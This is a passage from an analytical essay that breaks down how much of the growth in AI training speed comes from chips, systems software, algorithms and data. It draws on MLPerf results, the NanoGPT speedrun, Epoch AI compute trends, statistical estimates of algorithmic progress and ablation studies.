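AMD's MI355X, which has 3 nm compute dies, provides the most direct timed evidence on a node below 4 nm, because NVIDIA had not yet launched Rubin when the 2026 results came out. Eight MI355Xs took 8.27 minutes on the LoRA task. Eight GB300s, which are made on an older process and have the same maximum power of 1,400 watts per chip, took 5.61 minutes. What The Chip Happened finds a smaller gap of 21–26% between the MI355X and the B300, which comes in a more comparable eight-chip server. In both comparisons, differences in design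 and software outweighed the benefit of a full generation of manufacturing progress.

Comparing a new chip with an old one in the same round can overstate the improvement. The newsletter calculates that the GB300 was 5.4 times as fast as the H200 in 2026, which implies that the H200 took about 30 minutes. NVIDIA's own H200s took only 24.7 minutes in 2024, and against that time the GB300 would be 4.4 times as fast. Companies evidently stop tuning software for old chips or leave the job to less experienced submitters.

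### Better software on the same chip

MLPerf also shows how quickly systems software improves after a chip's release:

| Chip and task | Period | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| H100, GPT-3 | one year | 1.27 |
| H100 generation, LoRA | half a year | 1.26 |
| GB200, LoRA | one year | 1.40 |
| Blackwell, Llama 3.1 405B | half a year | 1.42 |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 8B | half a year | 1.23 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | three months | 1.27 |

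The 405B figure compares 2,496 chips in mid-2025 with 2,560 chips half a year later. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training v5.1 With Blackwell Ultra* puts the later run at 18.79 minutes, against 27.3 for the earlier one, and the table corrects for the extra chips. The 8,192-chip comparison gave a smaller software factor, 1.3, perhaps because large clusters are harder to use fully. The Llama 3.1 8B figure is the cleanest, because the same cloud company trained the same model on the same type of rack. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* gives 14.25 minutes, and half a year later Lambda needed 11.59.

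These gains shouldn't be projected forward as yearly rates. On the GPT-3 task, software made the H100 27% faster in the first year. Half a year later, the total speedup since the task's introduction was still only about 1.3x, according to IT-Online. Engineers seem to find most of the inefficiencies soon after a chip arrives, then face new ones with the next chip.

NVIDIA's work on DeepSeek-V3 shows what those problems are. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's parameters. Which experts a token will need isn't known in advance, so earlier software kept pausing while the server's ordinary processor worked out the sizes of the next calculations. NVIDIA moved that work onto the GPUs and merged small calculations to keep intermediate results on the chip. Together,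 these changes made training more than 8% faster. Sending data between experts while other calculations ran added another 8%, a faster way of assigning tokens to experts added 5%, and dividing layers more evenly among the chips added 4%.

These multiply to 1.27, which matches the total improvement NVIDIA reports over three months. The match may be a coincidence, since NVIDIA also switched part of the model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and gives no separate figure for that change. The gains also vary by model. Moving work onto the GPU and merging calculations sped up GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, by 93%.

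Even after this work, utilisation was far from 100%. DeepSeek-V3 ran at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each GB300, which is 33% of the chip's 8-bit peak or 66% of its 16-bit peak. The run used both formats. After its own year of improvements, the H100 reached 904 trillion on GPT-3, or 46% of its 8-bit peak. The two models are too different to compare fairly, but the figures fit Byrnes's claim, described earlier, that engineers work hard to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster.

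Published utilisation for the large runs listed earlier, from PaLM to Llama 4, ranges from 38% to 55%. The choice of software can account for much of a range this wide. Wizwand's *LLM Training on Llama2-70B (64 x H100-8)* compares four software packages that train the same model on 512 H100s. Utilisation ranges from 34.7% with PyTorch FSDP to 47.2% with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, so Megatron-LM is 1.36 times as fast.

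Adding chips also wastes some capacity. In the 2025 round, 256 GB200s trained Llama 3.1 405B in 240 minutes, and 2,496 trained it in 27.3 minutes. The larger run used 9.75 times as many chips but was 8.8 times as fast, so each chip was about a tenth less effective.

*FlashAttention* is the best-known single improvement in systems software. In *attention*, the step in which a Transformer weighs up earlier tokens, the table of weights grows with the square of the text's length. Older programs wrote this table to off-chip memory and read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough to fit in the SRAM beside the arithmetic units, and never stores the whole table. This moves far less data and gives the same result apart from rounding.

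According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original version of FlashAttention sped up some training runs threefold and others by less. By Amdahl's law, the benefit depends on how much of the run attention took up before. If it took up a quarter, even infinitely fast attention would make the whole run only 1.33 times as fast. Attention takes up a larger share of the time on long texts. FlashAttention also makes it possible to train on long texts where the run would otherwise run out of memory, a benefit that a speed-up factor doesn't measure.

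### The NanoGPT speedrun: a fixed machine

In the speedrun, which the AI researcher Keller Jordan started, competitors train a language model with at most about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They all use eight H100s and the same web text dataset, FineWeb. The clock stops when the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% on average (using the geometric mean). Competitors may change almost anything else, including the architecture, the optimiser and the code that runs on the chips.

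The first record, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive SI, a group that uses AI to do AI research, had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. In about two years, the time for the same task on the same machine had fallen by a factor of 35.

The gain averages nearly sixfold per year over those two years, or 1.66 times per year over the seven years since GPT-2. The lower figure is a better guide to how fast the field discovers improvements. The starting program reproduced GPT-2, a model from 2019, and researchers had found many better methods before anyone entered them in the race, so the higher figure counts several years of earlier discoveries as progress made in two.

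*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved, and divides them into machine learning and engineering:

| Change | Type | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how far back the model looks | Machine learning | 4 |
| Different batch sizes within one run | Machine learning | 4 |
| Aligning training examples with documents | Machine learning | 3 |
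| FlashAttention 3 | Engineering | 3 |
| "Backout", a change to the architecture | Machine learning | 2 |
| Six smaller changes | Machine learning | 6 |
| Five smaller changes | Engineering | 6 |

Machine learning changes saved 19 seconds and engineering changes saved 9. If those 28 seconds are the 20% in the title, the record was about 140 seconds beforehand. No single change saved more than 3% of that, so progress at this stage came from many small improvements. Over the whole competition, changes to the architecture seem to have contributed the most, though many records combined several kinds of change and sorting them involves judgement.

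The division into machine learning and engineering doesn't quite separate better learning from faster execution. Training time in the speedrun is:

time = tokens × operations per token / operations per second

Aligning examples with documents helps the model learn more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens. Attending to fewer earlier tokens reduces the operations needed per token. FlashAttention 3 and the other engineering changes let the chips perform operations faster. Wider use of a 16-bit number format also speeds up execution, although it is on the machine-learning list, but it saved only half a second.

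According to estimates of the tokens and operations behind each record, nearly all of the total speed-up came from needing fewer operations, and faster execution contributed a factor of only about 1.1. That seems low, because Byrnes mentions that updating PyTorch, the standard software library for training, saved 9% in 2024, and the engineering changes in the table are worth about another 7%. Together these exceed 1.1. Some algorithmic changes may have saved operations but lowered utilisation, so that some of the engineering work only made up for lost speed. The factor of 1.1 would then be the net gain.

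The starting program also left less room to speed up execution than most code does, because its developers had already optimised it and included FlashAttention. A slower starting program would have made systems software look more important.

### Tuning to one small task

A competition with a single fixed target rewards tricks that work only for that target. Entrants can choose the learning rate, batch size and length of training to suit one model, one dataset and one loss. They can also try many combinations because each run takes little more than a minute, whereas a developer can't repeat a 90-day training run thousands of times. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let AI agents work on a speedrun and released logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents searched settings and combined known methods well, but they produced few new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

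Short runs also exaggerate the value of removing fixed delays. If a program takes two seconds to load data and prepare the chips, eliminating that delay saves more than 2% of a 77-second run but a negligible share of a run lasting several months.

Still, the gains are only slightly smaller in tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is about 12 times as large as the 124-million-parameter one. Jordan has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scales. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than even the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the speedrun can't show which tricks would still help them. Its gains could also understate progress at the frontier, because it would miss any innovation that helps only with much more compute.

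MLCommons runs a stricter test called AlgoPerf. Competitors may change only the training algorithm, chiefly the optimiser, while the models, data and hardware stay fixed. The same algorithm has to train several unrelated models, for tasks such as recognising images and translating text, so a good result is more likely to carry over to new problems. But AlgoPerf doesn't measure gains from new architectures, which seem to have been the largest source of progress in the speedrun.

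### GPT-2 for $73

The nanochat project allows a broader comparison. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, and Byrnes divides this drop of nearly 600 times into factors of 6 for hardware prices, 5 for algorithms, 2.5 for systems software and 8 for data.

Rental prices and peak speeds support Byrnes's hardware factor of 6. In 2019, a Google TPU device with a 16-bit peak of 420 trillion operations per second rented for $8 an hour. Nanochat's run cost $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3.04 per chip-hour, and each H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second. A dollar therefore bought 6.2 times as much peak throughput in 2026. With the H100's 8-bit peak, the factor would be 12. That figure is appropriate only if the run used 8-bit numbers throughout, and part of the gain would then come from the software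 that made this possible.

Dividing the total by 6.2 leaves a factor of about 95 for algorithms, systems software and data together, close to the 100 that Byrnes's other three factors imply. So the total and the hardware factor have fairly firm support, and the combined software gain follows from them, but the split into 5, 2.5 and 8 is guesswork. To separate systems software from the other two, we would need to know GPT-2's training compute, which is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many times the model went through its data. Reasonable estimates of that number differ by a factor of three in either direction.

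In 2024, Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672, also with H100s. The later fall to $73 is a factor of about 9 on the same type of chip, so nearly all of it must come from software. But the two projects used different tests, and the newer one may just have better training data for the questions in its own test.

The speedrun's results don't match Byrnes's split well. He attributes a factor of 12.5 to algorithms and systems software together, but the speedrun gained a factor of 35 from those two sources without changing the data. If the full factor of 35 carried over to nanochat, data would account for only a factor of 2.7. It seems more likely that some of the tricks work only in the speedrun, which would put the contribution of data between 2.7 and Byrnes's 8. This range assumes that his other factors are about right.

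### Speed-ups over unoptimised code

Speed-ups are much larger in an internal Anthropic test in which AI models rewrite a piece of training code to make it run faster. Anthropic reports that its best model of May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and that its model of April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast.

These figures measure how well the AI models can program, and they depend heavily on the code the models start from. Anthropic gives them unoptimised code. Byrnes guesses that optimisation could speed up an early, careless program by a factor of perhaps 20, but by only about 3 once engineers have worked on it for many months. Developers spend years tuning the software for frontier training, and even the best programmer can't raise utilisation above 100%.

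The 17-fold rise from 3 to 52 therefore doesn't mean that frontier training became 17 times as fast in a year. NVIDIA's 1.27-fold gain on DeepSeek-V3 better indicates how much a few months of expert work can speed up software that is already good. AI models that write fast code could still speed up frontier training by adapting software to new chips sooner, or by cutting the weeks of programming needed to try some architectures, but Anthropic's test doesn't measure either effect.

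## Statistical studies of published models

MLPerf and the speedrun time fixed tasks, and neither requires training a new frontier model. To measure how the frontier itself got faster, researchers rely on what developers disclose about their models, such as the number of chips, the length of the run and the scores on public tests. With enough models, they can estimate how fast N and P grew in T = C / (N × P × U), and how fast the C needed for a given capability fell. The hardware trends are fairly well established, but central estimates of the software trend range from about 3 to about 20 times per year.

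### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The training compute of the largest models has grown about 4.2 times per year since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Rearranging the equation gives C = N × P × U × T, so this growth must come from more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or longer runs. Epoch AI estimated most of these trends separately by fitting a constant yearly growth rate to each, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did for chip specifications. It then repeated the calculation on 500 random samples of the same models to see how much a few models affected the result.

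| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Throughput per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | |

The first three rates multiply to 3.65, less than 4.17. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing information, since a developer may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run. For models where all three quantities are known, their product grew by a factor of 4.27 per year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

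Epoch AI left out utilisation because only 22 models had an estimate. Among those models, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 per year (90% interval: 1.0–1.2), which would give it a log share of about 7%. This weak trend fits the published figures listed earlier, which showed no clear rise.

The other shares depend somewhat on how many models count as the largest. With the top five instead of the top ten, the share due to the number of chips rises from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in throughput per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times per year, perhaps because the earlier start captures more of the jump that came with Tensor Cores.

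Longer runs account for a third of the growth in training compute, but they don't make training faster. A developer who gets 1.53 times the compute by running a cluster longer also waits 1.53 times as long for the model. Runs can't keep lengthening at this yearly rate for long, because a three-month run would take just over two years after five years of growth. The rest of the growth came from the clusters' peak throughput, which rose by 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4 times per year. On a log scale, more chips account for 60% of that rise and faster chips for 40%.

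Data on AI supercomputers supports a similar conclusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the 16-bit performance of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 per year (90% interval: 2.4–2.7). The number of chips and the performance per chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 per year. The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general grew more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 per year, but the leading supercomputers mostly use the leading chips.

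Neither dataset separates process gains from design gains, but the earlier comparison of chip generations gives a rough upper limit on the process gain. Dense 16-bit throughput rose eightfold from the A100 to the B200, and better processes could explain at most a factor of 2.2 to 2.7, or 37–47% of the increase on a log scale. If the same share applies to Epoch AI's trend for throughput per chip, finer nodes made clusters at most 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast each year as the year before, which is 15–19% of the growth in cluster throughput. The two chip upgrades cover only 2020 to 2024, so the limit for the whole period could be somewhat different.

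### How to infer a software gain

Researchers can't measure software quality directly, so they infer its improvement in two ways. One is to choose a level of performance, find models from different dates that reached it, and see how fast the training compute fell. The other is to fit a formula in which performance depends on both training compute and date. If later models perform better than earlier ones with the same compute, researchers attribute the difference to software. They then compare the effect of a year with the effect of extra compute to get a yearly rate of improvement.

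Results from the first method depend on the chosen level, and few models reach exactly the same level. The second method averages over many levels. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the model and the amount of data or compute. No such formula is likely to be exactly true.

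The same essay raises a problem with the definition. The software gain between 2020 and 2024 could mean how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less the 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. The two differ if the gain depends on scale. For the hypothetical architecture described earlier, which was worth a factor of 2 in a small run and 20 in a large one, the first measure gives 20 and the second gives 2. Studies that look for ways to match an old model with less compute use the second measure.

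### Image recognition

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used the first method. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown took public code for well-known image-recognition networks and trained each one from scratch until it matched AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes.

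EfficientNet, from 2019, reached the target with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012. It took 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as many operations. How much each of these two factors contributed varied a lot between networks. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so it used only 4.3 times less compute overall.

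Small choices in method affect these figures. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if Hernandez and Brown had used that point as the target, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. They also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly each step changes the parameters, which often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly affected the final accuracy. However, the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, halved every 17 months, almost the same rate as the 16 months for AlexNet.

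The study counts only operations, so it misses systems gains and the benefit of shorter number formats. It also leaves out AlexNet's advance over earlier programs, which might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match its accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown tentatively combined their result with an estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The algorithmic gain for AlexNet-level performance over those years was a factor of 25, making the combined gain a factor of 7.5 million. Algorithms contributed 20% of this on a log scale. They thought 25 was probably too low for the frontier at the time, because algorithmic gains in translation had been faster.

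Erdil and Besiroglu used the second method on more than a hundred image-recognition models. Their formula predicts accuracy from effective compute and effective data, and both can grow through scaling or through better algorithms. The fitted equation for effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, is:

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

One year of progress adds 0.159. Without that progress, the same increase would take about 2.8 times the training compute, because 0.154 × ln 2.8 is 0.159. When Erdil and Besiroglu refit their model on random samples of their data, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months on average, a gain of about 2.5 times per year. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of roughly 10 down to 1.4 times.

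They also applied Shapley division to the predicted improvement in accuracy between pairs of models:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI sums up the full set of comparisons as about 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The balance shifted from algorithms toward compute over time. "Compute" here includes more chips, better chips and longer runs, and the data share refers to the number of images, not their quality.

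Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for single accuracy targets show how sensitive the first method can be. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and for 84% every 5.4 months. For 88%, close to the best models of the time, it supposedly halved every 20 days. (These figures count only the network's single best guess, so they aren't comparable with AlexNet's 79.1%.)

The second method can separate algorithms from compute only if some models used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their year. If every model of 2020 used ten times as much as every model of 2018, the formula couldn't separate the effect of the date from the effect of compute. The discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the study, covers whether researchers could train models with unusual amounts of compute themselves. This would be hard to do fairly, because techniques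 for large models often do worse than older ones in small runs.

### Language models and the factor of 22,000

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. Their formula is a modified scaling law:

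loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Lower loss means better predictions. Effective parameters and effective data are the actual number of parameters and amount of data multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. A model from 2020 can therefore behave like a larger model from 2016 that was trained on more text.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula by using each to predict the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5–14.3). This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which later work usually rounds to 3. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

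The fitted coefficients imply that each year models became about 2.5 times as efficient in their use of data, but only about 6% more efficient in their use of parameters. Neither figure is statistically significant alone, because the evidence can't reliably separate the two gains. Their combined effect is much more certain. Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total stayed about the same. Models can use data more efficiently because of better algorithms or better text, so the total includes gains from both.

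Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that software improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Together, these gains amount to a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a log scale, software contributed 42% of the increase and compute 58%.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no model in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. Compounding a yearly rate over many years also magnifies any error in it. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months gives a factor of 7,400 over nine years and 20,000 over ten. Over nine years, the two ends of the confidence interval give factors of about 190 and 17 million. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines the figure with controlled experiments, described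 in the next section.

Ho and colleagues also applied Shapley division to the predicted improvement between well-known models. Larger models and datasets contributed 60–95% of it and software 5–40%. Larger models and datasets contributed 81% of the improvement from a typical 2012 neural network to GPT-3. Software's share is mostly lower than the 42% above because this calculation divides the improvement in text prediction, while the earlier one divides the growth in effective compute.

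"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" added a separate term for the Transformer and estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the total software gain on a log scale, or nearly two years of progress.

### Recent estimates

Text prediction is a narrow measure of what current models can do, but most other tests don't last long enough to show a trend. New models soon score close to 100%, while models from a few years earlier score close to zero on the tests that replace them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty:

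score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The scores of models that took both an easy and a hard test show how much the two tests differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

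To find the software gain, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimates of k come from families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. Using the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models. Each year's software gains were therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units per year, so software accounted for a little over half of the increase.

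This estimate depends heavily on k, which varies between families:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Software gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from software, so b rises faster. It would also take more compute to match each unit of improvement without better software. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for Llama 3.1. They distrust the result but had no good reason to exclude it. Each family contains only four models, so the central figure of 6 comes from twelve models by one company.

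Estimating k from all models at once gives a lower software gain, of 2.7 to 3.5 times per year. This figure is probably too low, because models with more compute tend to be newer and have better software, so the fit attributes some of the software's effect to compute. Direct comparisons between earlier models and later ones that matched them with less compute give gains of 2 to 400 times per year, with a median of about 10.

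Direct comparisons of models released close together can produce absurd annual rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year. The gain more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than a month of progress.

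Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, also used direct comparisons. He estimated *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. His median result is a 16-fold reduction per year. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who only needs to match an existing model can also learn from it.

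Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) get a much lower figure of 3 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume, as Gwern does, that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so even this slower progress might not have happened without more chips.

In a 2026 review of these studies for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change depending on the day. The guess includes post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and solve problems.

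| Source | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, updated data | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, all models pooled | 2.7–3.5 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, model families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparisons | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 |

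The ranges mix 95% intervals, 80% intervals and simple spreads of results, so their widths aren't strictly comparable. The first row's range is wider than the original paper's because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

The estimates differ a great deal as yearly factors but less as log shares. We can combine them with the hardware trend, in which the peak throughput of training clusters grew 2.4 times per year. If utilisation stays constant, the time to reach a fixed capability then falls as follows:

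| Software gain per year | Training gets faster each year by | Software's log share | Process gain's log share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 times | 44% | 10% |
| 3 | 7.1 times | 56% | 8% |
| 10 | 24 times | 73% | 5% |
| 50 | 119 times | 82% | 3% |

The last column uses the upper limit of 1.18 per year for finer nodes. Across Ho's interval, software therefore contributes roughly 45–80% of the speed-up and finer nodes at most about 10%. Most of the rest comes from buying more chips.

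### Objections and replies

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the fitted formulas treat all models from the same year as having equally good software, although some companies have better algorithms and data than others. If the companies with better software also use more compute, the formulas overstate the benefit of compute and the estimated software gain is too low. If better software instead leads companies to use less compute, the estimate is too high.

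A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten times the compute really adds 1 unit of capability, and every developer's software adds 0.5 units per year. The true software gain is then 10^0.5, or 3.2 times per year. Now suppose there are two developers. One has better software, worth a constant 0.5 units, and one uses ten times as much compute as the other.

| Who uses more compute | Apparent value of ten times the compute | Estimated software gain per year |
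|---|---|---|
| The developer with better software | 1.5 units | 2.2 |
| The developer with worse software | 0.5 units | 10 |

The data on the two developers would look regular in both cases, so a good statistical fit can't rule out the problem. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated.

Estimating k within a single family of models largely avoids this bias, because the models share a developer and a recipe. That strengthens the case for the factor of 6 over the pooled estimate. But the estimate is uncertain because the sample is very small, and Meta's k may not apply to other companies.

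Post-training is harder to account for. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it, so most estimates mainly reflect the initial training. Leaving out post-training could distort the results in either direction. If developers use more compute for post-training each year without disclosing it, the analysis will attribute the resulting improvements to software. But a study that looks only at text prediction misses improvements in post-training methods.

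There is little evidence on how large those improvements are. Anthropic informally estimates 3 times per year but gives no reasoning. Ho and a co-author estimate that the gain from early reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem step by step before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times more compute on some science and mathematics tests. That looks more like a single jump than a yearly rate. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their capability scale nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. But this began several months before the first reasoning models, and their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

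Developers may also train their models to do well on particular tests without improving them as much at other tasks, in which case the estimates would overstate the software gain. Ho thinks this deserves only a small correction, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks, but he can't say how small. Tests of text prediction are perhaps less affected than question-and-answer tests, and the study that relied on them has one of the lowest central estimates.

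Ho's main reply to all these objections is that different methods agree on a gain of several times per year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho worked on two of the studies and all of them draw on the public record of models. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used the same amount of training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. This comparison covers only one test and two models. Converting the difference in score into a compute saving also requires an estimate of how MMLU scores rise with training compute, and that estimate comes from GPT models that aren't reasoning models.

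Even if the rates are right, better algorithms may explain little of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain per year would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho doubts that changes in architecture explain such a factor, because the two models are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to examples written by other AI models, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

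*Distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to match an old model without making it easier to train a better one.

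Distillation can't be the whole explanation, since Ho and colleagues found a gain of 6 times per year after excluding models they knew to be distilled, and about 5 times per year with those models included. But developers don't always disclose distillation, and by 2025 many models probably learned from some AI-written text.

Scale-dependent gains could explain another part. In Byrnes's example, developers switch to Transformers and afterwards only make them bigger. Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He notes that the best models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than an old architecture whose advantage grows with scale.

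## Controlled experiments on algorithms and data

Researchers can't tell from published models whether the software gain comes mainly from better data, new algorithms or a few architectures whose advantage grows with scale, because developers change all of these at once. In controlled experiments, researchers train models that differ in a single component, such as the optimiser, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The ratio is the new component's compute-equivalent gain. In an *ablation*, they start with a modern model and put an older component back.

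Repeating a frontier run just to compare components would cost far too much. Most of these experiments use less than a millionth of a frontier model's training compute, so their relevance to frontier training depends largely on whether their results hold at larger scales.

### Small changes to small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time:

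| Newer component | What the component does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers within a layer | 1.17 |
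| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are over time | under 1.05 |

Combined, these changes achieved less than the product of their separate gains. Going from an early Transformer recipe to a modern one should have given a 3.55× gain, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Going from an LSTM, the kind of language model that Transformers replaced, to a modern Transformer should have given 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components suit each other. Putting an old component into a modern model might therefore make it perform worse than the old model did, and measuring the modern component's value by that swap would overestimate it.

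Analysts who multiply published gains from many separate innovations will therefore tend to overestimate the total. But the size of the error is uncertain because the combined figures come from lines fitted through many runs. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that gains multiplied almost perfectly, though they combined only three changes. They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each:

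| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes simplify the attention step to save memory or computation. Sanderson and colleagues call them "compute-dependent" because they harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. They call the first three "compute-independent", meaning these help at every scale.

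The results support that label only weakly. The combined gain of the three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and two sizes are too few to show whether it would keep falling in larger models. The table also contains an inconsistency. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so by the paper's definition its gain should have been at least 1.

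FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 with the same number of operations, a systems gain that its measured gain of 1.00 does not include.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

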